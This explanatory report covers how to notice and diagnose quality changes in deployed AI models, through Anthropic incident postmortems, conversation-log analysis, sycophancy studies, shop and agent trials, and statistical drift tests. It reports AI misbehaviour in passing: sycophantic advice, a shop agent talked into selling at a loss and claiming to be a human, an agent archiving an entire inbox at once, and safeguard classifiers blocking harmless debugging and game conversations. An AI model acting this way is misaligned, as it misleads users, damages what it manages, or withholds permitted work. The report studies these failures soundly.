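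The first bug, introduced on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers greatly increased that share. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never rose above 0.18%.

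A second bug, introduced on August 25, occasionally made the model produce very unlikely words or characters, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of an answer to an English prompt or an obvious syntax error in code. The third involved an approximate method for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. An older workaround had been hiding this problem until late August, when Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, and the bug behaved differently when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

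The users were right that quality had fallen, but their reports did not point to a cause because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms and many people continued to get normal answers. Routing was also "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server was likely to stay there. Suppose 10,000 users send 50 requests each, and 0.8% of all requests go wrong. If the errors are random, about a third of the users get at least one bad answer and hardly anyone gets more than three. If routing is completely sticky, 80 users get only bad answers and the other 9,920 get none, so the 80 would be certain that the model had deteriorated and nearly everyone they asked would disagree.

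The same arithmetic helps explain why such a fault can be hard to see in an average. If misrouting cut the success rate on a request from 80% to 60%, a bug affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall rate by only 0.16 percentage points. If it affected 16% of requests, the rate would fall by 3.2 points, still less than twice the standard error of a score on 500 items. Anthropic's evaluations also did not run continuously on the production systems, where the routing error was.

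Another reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that writes a stray character into a program may see the error message, correct the line and still pass the test. A benchmark that scores only the finished program records a success, but a user watching the work sees the mistake and has to wait for the correction and pay for it.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation because they limit engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. The company says specific examples from users helped it isolate the bugs. After finding the third bug, in Claude Haiku 3.5, it noticed that the same bug could explain complaints about Claude Opus 3 and reversed the change there too. It also reversed the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, but never reproduced the bug on that model, so some Sonnet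 4 users may have been complaining about a fault that nobody has confirmed.

Anthropic fixed the routing, added a check for unexpected characters, and replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

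### Claude Code, March to April 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating reports that Claude Code, its programming tool, had got worse. The following month it published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic had made three changes to the product that affected quality. None altered a model's weights, and developers who used the same models directly through the API were unaffected.

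| Change | Reason | Effect | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default effort setting from high to medium | Long waits made the tool appear frozen | Users found it less intelligent | March 4 to April 7 |
| Deleted the model's earlier reasoning when a user returned after an hour | To make resuming a session faster | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn | March 26 to April 10 |
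| Told the model to keep its messages short | Opus 4.7 was wordy | Worse code | April 16 to 20 |

Anthropic's tests had given it little reason to expect trouble. They showed that, on most tasks, the model was slightly less capable but much quicker at medium effort. The change to stored reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by staff. Anthropic tested the instruction about length for several weeks and saw no scores fall.

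Users complained that the tool was forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent, that it chose tools oddly, and that they reached their usage limits sooner. Fortune (2026) described a wave of complaints after Anthropic "quietly" made changes, though Anthropic says a message in the product explained the lower effort setting. Because the changes reached different users at different times, their combined effect again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

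This time Anthropic's own staff did not reproduce the faults at first either. Months of daily use had made them familiar with Claude Code, but many of them used a version built for trying out new features, which was configured slightly differently from the one customers had. An internal experiment with message queues made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the tool displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

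Users and measurements hardly disagreed about the effects of the effort setting. The tests had shown a small loss of quality in return for speed, and Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. It first tried making the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so it reversed the change. No benchmark could have settled whether the extra speed was worth the loss of quality, because that depended on what users wanted.

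The complaints about forgetfulness were almost literally correct, because the model kept working while losing its record of why it had made earlier edits. Users described the symptom well enough to suggest where to look, though they could not have known that a faulty deletion caused it.

The evidence about the length instruction is weaker. Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately removed the instruction. Testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some drops by chance, though the same drop is less likely to occur by chance in two models. The instruction was in use for only four days, so it can't explain complaints made in March. Anthropic introduced it on the day it released Opus 4.7, so anyone who upgraded that day got new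 weights and a new prompt together and couldn't tell their effects apart.

Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality. It also had its automated reviewer check the faulty code again, this time with related code included. Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging for automated review, though the task was easier than the original one because Anthropic already knew which changes contained the bug.

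### Fable 5, July 2026

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after its launch, when the US government imposed export controls on it. Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked this technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests would still go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warned that harmless requests in routine coding and debugging would be blocked more often than before.

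The scores buyers had seen by then came from the June version, which had led many rankings. Within days of the model's return, some users said it had got worse. Mercor, a company that runs its own AI benchmarks, retested it and published the results in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, software engineering | about 65% | 54.8% |
| Its integration tasks | 61.33% | 59.33% |
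| Its observability tasks (debugging from system records) | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Users who thought the product had become worse at debugging were right. These results don't suggest that the weights had deteriorated, which would probably have lowered the other scores too. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging, which Anthropic had said the classifier would interrupt. A lawyer and a programmer could therefore have disagreed about whether Fable 5 had changed and both been right about their own work.

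Mercor attributes the fall to the classifier, but it compared two dates and did not run the same version with the classifier switched off. The size of the fall leaves some doubt about the mechanism. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE as a whole. If it does about as well on the debugging tasks, and simply replaced Fable 5 on some of them, it must have taken over about four-fifths of them to produce a 19-point fall. Alternatively, changing models in the middle of a task may itself lower the score.

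Testers had already run into this problem with the June version. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, Claude Code recorded model switches in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked, and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

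Anthropic kept the fallback but made the classifiers more precise. In August, it updated the biology classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to another model by about 85%. Fable 5.1 followed in September, and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false alarms about cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

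At that launch, Anthropic also published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same table. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to a footnote that attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity safeguards had intervened. Such a table lets buyers see roughly how much the safeguards lowered the score on that benchmark, without waiting for users to complain.

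### Noticing a change and finding its cause

In these incidents, users were better at noticing that something had changed than at working out why. They noticed changes partly because they used the complete product on a wide range of real tasks, so they met faults in parts of the configuration that the tests did not cover. But they could not vary one part of the configuration while holding the rest constant. A Claude Code user in April 2026 had no practical way to tell whether a poor answer came from lower effort, lost reasoning, a new instruction or an unusually hard problem.

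Users' descriptions were most useful when they were specific. "It has got dumber" could describe almost any fault, but a Thai word in an English answer points to the part of the system that chooses words. Anthropic says that users who sent it feedback, or who posted specific, reproducible examples online, ultimately allowed it to find and fix the Claude Code problems. A company could ask its employees to save the prompt, the answer and the time whenever a model seems worse, and to keep their theories about the cause separate.

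Measurement was much better at locating the fault once somebody had a specific suspicion. Engineers could remove one line of a prompt or run a small program that reproduced the error, and Mercor could compare debugging with other work. Sycophancy is also fairly easy to test for once someone has named it, for example by giving the model many bad plans and counting how often it approves. The scores that looked reassuring before each investigation were mostly averages, or came from tests of something else.

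However, there are only four incidents, and three come from one company. The people who noticed the problem also differed in how well they knew the model. OpenAI's testers had long experience with earlier versions of GPT-4o but little with the new one, and Anthropic's staff had used Claude Code for months without reproducing its bugs. Companies also wrote most of the published explanations. Anthropic could be right about the bugs it found but wrong that they explain all the complaints, and outsiders have no good way to check.

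### Complaints that leave no postmortem

These incidents are well known because the users turned out to be right. A company that investigates a wave of complaints and finds nothing has little reason to publish a detailed report, so readers of postmortems overestimate how often complaints are justified.

| | Users complain | Users do not complain |
|---|---|---|
| There is a fault | A postmortem, if the company finds the cause and publishes it | Usually no public record |
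| There is no fault | The complaints fade, usually without a report | Nothing to report |

Suppose a company gets 20 waves of complaints in a year, four of them caused by real faults, and publishes postmortems only for those four. Readers of the postmortems will see users proved right every time, when the true rate is one in five. Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers, but Anthropic has said that the early reports in both 2025 and 2026 were hard to tell from normal variation, which implies that it receives many complaints when it knows of no fault.

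Chance alone will produce some disagreements between users and measurements. Suppose a model consistently fails 10% of tasks, and 100,000 people each give it 20 tasks a week. The average user will see two failures a week, but about 4,300 users will see five or more in a given week. To them, the model will seem to fail at least two and a half times as often as usual. If even a few hundred of them post about it, they will find plenty of others who agree, although the model hasn't changed. People may also give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it, then blame the model when it fails more often.

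The published record is also biased against measurement. When a test exposes a fault before release, the developer can fix it before users encounter it, so there is no incident to explain. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before its postmortem. A fair comparison of its testers and its metrics would require knowing what each had indicated about all five updates and any versions OpenAI decided not to release.

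Mercor's tests of Fable 5 are less affected by this selection, because Mercor ran them when the model returned and published the unchanged APEX-Agents score along with the fall in APEX-SWE. A company could keep a similar record of complaints by writing each one down before investigating it and noting the outcome even when it finds nothing. After 20 or 30 entries, it would have a rough idea of how often a complaint that "the model has got worse" reflects a real fault, and whether some employees' complaints do so more often than others'.

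## Observing a model over months of service

To find out what a model does in conversations that nobody complained about, a developer or deployer can analyse its usage logs, which store everyone's conversations. The logs of a popular product contain far more conversations than any one person could have, but they are too long to read and full of private information.

### Turning conversations into counts

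Anthropic's Clio system, now called Anthropic Insights, has AI models read users' conversations and shows analysts only descriptions of large groups of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works.

1. An analyst asks a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. A model answers it for every conversation, leaving out private details.
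2. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, or clusters, placing each one in the cluster whose average is nearest.
4. The system discards clusters that come from too few conversations or accounts.
5. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and another check removes any summary that still contains private information.
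6. A model arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, and the analyst sees the titles and the number of conversations under each.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio can reveal faults that no single conversation would show. Anthropic compared how often its safety classifiers flagged conversations in each cluster with how concerning another model rated the cluster. The comparison showed that the classifiers were flagging harmless conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

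The privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from the summaries. The protections also make mistakes harder to find. In a pilot described by Anthropic (2026), groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations. The results depended on how the researchers worded their questions, and nobody could read the conversations to check the answers. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. The 94% accuracy for topics may therefore not apply to subtler questions about behaviour.

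### Sycophancy in 38,000 requests for advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used the system to study the model's behaviour as well as its users'. From a random sample of a million conversations in March and April 2026, the researchers kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In 37,657 of these, people asked what to do in their own lives. Another Claude model checked each conversation for sycophancy, such as agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side.

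It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were the subject of 12% of the conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones. Someone who mostly asks Claude about their marriage will therefore find it sycophantic more often than the 9% average.

Claude's rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships was 16 percentage points above the average, and Anthropic's figures on disagreement explain little of that gap. Anthropic points out that people disagreed with Claude more often in these conversations (21%, against 15% in other areas), and that sycophancy was more common when they did (18%, against 9%). But if disagreement adds nine points to the risk, six points more disagreement adds only about 0.06 × 9 = 0.5 points. The one-sided stories people tell about relationships may matter more,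 or disagreement may have a much stronger effect on this subject.

An earlier study, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), also found that Claude's behaviour depends heavily on the subject. It started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than mostly facts. Claude models then identified 3,307 values in the replies. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, while "healthy boundaries" was especially common in advice about relationships. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when the user wanted something harmful or prohibited. Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8% of the time, but Huang and colleagues warn that a Claude model may be biased towards finding helpfulness in another Claude model's answers.

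A large sample from one week cannot show change over time. To learn whether a model has become more sycophantic since spring, a company has to ask the same question about samples from both periods and use the same AI model to judge both sets. Otherwise, a change of judge could look like a change in the model's behaviour.

Logs also don't show whether an answer was right. The judge in the guidance study could see that Claude had accepted a one-sided story, but not whether the story was true. The record also ends when the user leaves. About 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, but Anthropic could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. A deployer may be better able to find out what happened afterward, because it can link conversations to later events such as a refund or a reopened support request.

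A system that reports only large clusters will also miss rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Researchers can search for less common behaviour directly, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) did by screening nearly 1.5 million interactions for signs that AI was disempowering its users. But Tamkin and colleagues caution that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

### A shop and a village

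Researchers can also give a model a job and record what happens over weeks, including consequences that don't appear in chat logs. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the AI safety evaluator Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shopkeeper, called Claudius, lost money. According to Anthropic, mischievous employees talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

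The losses are the best example here of a problem that takes weeks to see. A discount for one customer can look like good service, and only the shop's accounts show that the discounts are ruining it. The blazer episode could have happened on the first day, though it was more likely to happen at some point over a month.

In the second phase the shop became profitable, though The Decoder reports that the trial also exposed deep flaws in the agents' ability to work on their own. According to Anthropic, Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with revised instructions, new tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash as its boss. Because all of this changed together, the profits don't show how much better the newer models were at running a shop. To find out, Anthropic would have to test the old model with the new set-up and the newer models with the old one.

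It would also need to run each combination several times, because the sales in one month are not independent trials. A price set in the first week affects what customers ask for in the third. The customers were also unusual, since they worked for an AI company and some enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper. The first phase shows that Sonnet 3.7 could be talked into selling at a loss in this set-up, but not how often that would happen in another shop or whether better instructions would have prevented it.

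The AI Village makes it easier to compare models because several work on the same goal in the same environment. AI Digest, which runs the Village, explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google workspace, and that all share a group chat. They get a new open-ended goal every one to four weeks, such as raising money for charity. In nine months, 19 models took part and the agents pursued 16 goals, each for 20 to 80 hours. The agents ran for two hours every weekday at first and later for four, which adds up to roughly 400 to 800 hours over the nine months.

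Google's Gemini 3 Pro sometimes behaved strangely. Given the goal of emptying its inbox, it archived every email at once. While playing chess, it seemed to think that its computer was operated by a human who was getting slow and needed coffee. If other agents with the same tools do nothing similar, the cause is more likely to be the model than the set-up. But agents that share a chat can influence one another, so their behavior is not independent.

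An evaluator could reproduce either of Gemini's oddities without running a trial for weeks. For example, they could give several models a full inbox 50 times each and count how often each model archives everything. Long trials are a good source of such tests because they produce situations the evaluator would not have thought of.

### Testing whether the model has changed

Months of observations describe a single model only if there has been no drift, which is a change in behaviour under the same model name. A deployer can check for drift by saving some of the model's answers and later comparing them with new answers to the same prompts. The comparison has to cover many answers, because even an unchanged model normally gives different answers to the same prompt.

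Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The tester collects old and new answers to the same prompts and measures how similar two answers are by how often they have the same character in the same position. The test statistic is

D = (average similarity between old answers) + (average similarity between new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between an old and a new answer).

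If the model hasn't changed, a new answer is about as similar to an old one as two old answers are to each other, so D is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.40 among old answers, 0.40 among new answers, and 0.35 between old and new, then D = 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.10. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers randomly between the two groups, recalculates D, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the old and new answers come from different distributions.

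In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt from each of the two sources being compared, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as compressing the weights to save money. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

Later tests are much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the one-letter prompt "x" and record the log probabilities it assigns to the most likely first tokens of its answer, which give more information than the answer alone. They then compare the averages from two periods. They checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 services. They could not confirm these changes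 because the providers they asked either didn't reply or wouldn't give details. The method also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the services available to them through the gateway OpenRouter supply.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) then found a way to detect changes without log probabilities. They use the model's least random setting and look for prompts to which it still gives two different first words about equally often. A tiny change in the weights can make the model start with the same word every time. If the two words are equally likely, three answers from an unchanged model will all start with the same word a quarter of the time, so one prompt is weak evidence. With five such prompts, this will happen on all of them only about once in a thousand checks.

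One study monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI, one of the providers, confirmed in its public changelog that it had started sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

The newest of these tests relies on models picking some numbers more often than others when asked for a random one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five questions of this kind and compare how often each choice comes up, using a chi-squared test for each question. They tried it on 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models they examined most closely, 50 answers per question were enough to detect a swapped model, or correctly find no swap, more than 99.5% of the time.

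| Test | What it compares | Answers needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Whole answers | About 10 old and 10 new for each of 20 to 25 prompts | Under $1 per prompt set |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Log probabilities of the first piece of an answer | 24 old and 24 new for one prompt | About $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | First words on nearly tied prompts | 50 old and 3 new for each of 5 prompts | About $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
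| Miao and colleagues | Choices from short lists | 1,000 old and 50 new for each of 5 prompts | $0.003 to $0.048 per check |

A company that tests a model for changes every day at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 18 false alarms a year, even if the model never changes. Chauvin and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2025 study by reporting a change only when the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

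Even a real alarm doesn't show that the model got worse. Miao and colleagues found that a small configuration change could trigger one even when the model stayed the same. Gao and colleagues found that the size of a difference was only moderately related to the change in accuracy on programming tasks.

A test can also miss a change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's test to companies that resell access to models, and warns that passing it does not prove that a company is serving the right model. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July 2026 mostly affected debugging, so questions about random numbers would probably have missed it. A deployer should therefore include some prompts from its own work in the test.

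### What carries over to a new version

After a silent configuration change, an employee may keep checking the same parts of every answer even though the errors now occur elsewhere. An announced update at least gives the employee a reason to recheck where the errors occur. When a provider retires a model, a company using it has to move to another, even if the old one was working well.

An update can let more errors go unchecked even when the new model is more accurate overall. Suppose half of the questions an employee asks a model concern contracts and half concern tax. The old model gets 90% of the contract questions right and 50% of the tax questions, so the employee has learned to check every tax answer and trust the rest. The new model gets 80% of the contract questions right and 95% of the tax questions, which raises overall accuracy from 70% to 87.5%. But if the employee's habits stay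 the same, the share of all answers that are wrong and unchecked rises from 5% to 10%.

There is little direct evidence on how users adapt when they change versions, though Gao and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and others as showing that updates can disrupt the productivity of people who work with AI. Comparisons between models suggest what users have to relearn. In one conversation from Anthropic's guidance study, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept changing its answer when the user objected. Claude Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy, but it also pointed to anxious thoughts the user had described elsewhere in the conversation. Someone used to the older model giving in would need to interpret the newer one's agreement differently.

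A shared brand name doesn't reliably show how much will change when a deployer switches models. When Gao and colleagues measured how much the text of different models varied, two generations of Llama were close together, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview version of GPT-4 were not. The nearly tied prompts that Chauvin and colleagues use to detect changes hardly transfer between models, so a deployer has to find new ones after each switch.

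Knowledge of the work carries over best. The employee still knows which mistakes are serious, what a good answer looks like and how to check one quickly. The employee has to relearn where the new model fails, which instructions it needs, and how far to trust it when it sounds confident. General experience with AI may not help much. In the experiment by He, Shorrer and Xia, people with more of it were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices.

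### A deployer's own checks

Official guidance so far describes the problem better than it explains what companies should do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the research. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the resulting report, sets out gaps and open questions and quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on methods. NIST's six categories of monitoring are functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Companies can use these categories as a checklist, but they still have to design the checks themselves.

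A sensible first step is to use a fixed version of the model, if the provider offers one, instead of a name that always points to the latest version. This should keep the weights the same, though the provider may still change the serving software or safety classifiers. A fixed version also lets the company choose when to switch, until the provider retires it.

The company can then build a private set of test cases from real failures. Anthropic's guidance study similarly used conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Newer models had to continue these conversations as if they had written the earlier replies. This test is deliberately hard, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

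A test set made only of an old model's failures can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose the old model fails at random on one request in five, and the company saves 200 of its failures. If the old model tries those 200 again, it will fail only about 40 of them. A new model that also fails 40 is no better, although it seems to have fixed 160 problems. The company should run both models on the set. It should also include requests that the old model handled well, since otherwise it won't notice if the new model fails on them.

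Someone should also regularly read a random sample of conversations, if customers have agreed to this. If they read 50 a week, they will probably see a fault that affects 1% of conversations within a month. An AI model can then count any new kind of fault across the whole log.

Users will still find some faults first, so they need an easy way to report them. Their reports are more useful if the company logs every change to its own prompts and tools, along with any alarms from its tests for drift. If complaints increase just after an alarm and the company has changed nothing, the first thing to check for is a change by the provider.

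When the provider releases a successor, the company should run it alongside the old model for a few weeks and have the employee who knows the old one best compare their answers without knowing which model wrote which. The company has to do this before the provider retires the old model, because afterwards it will have only the old model's saved answers for comparison.
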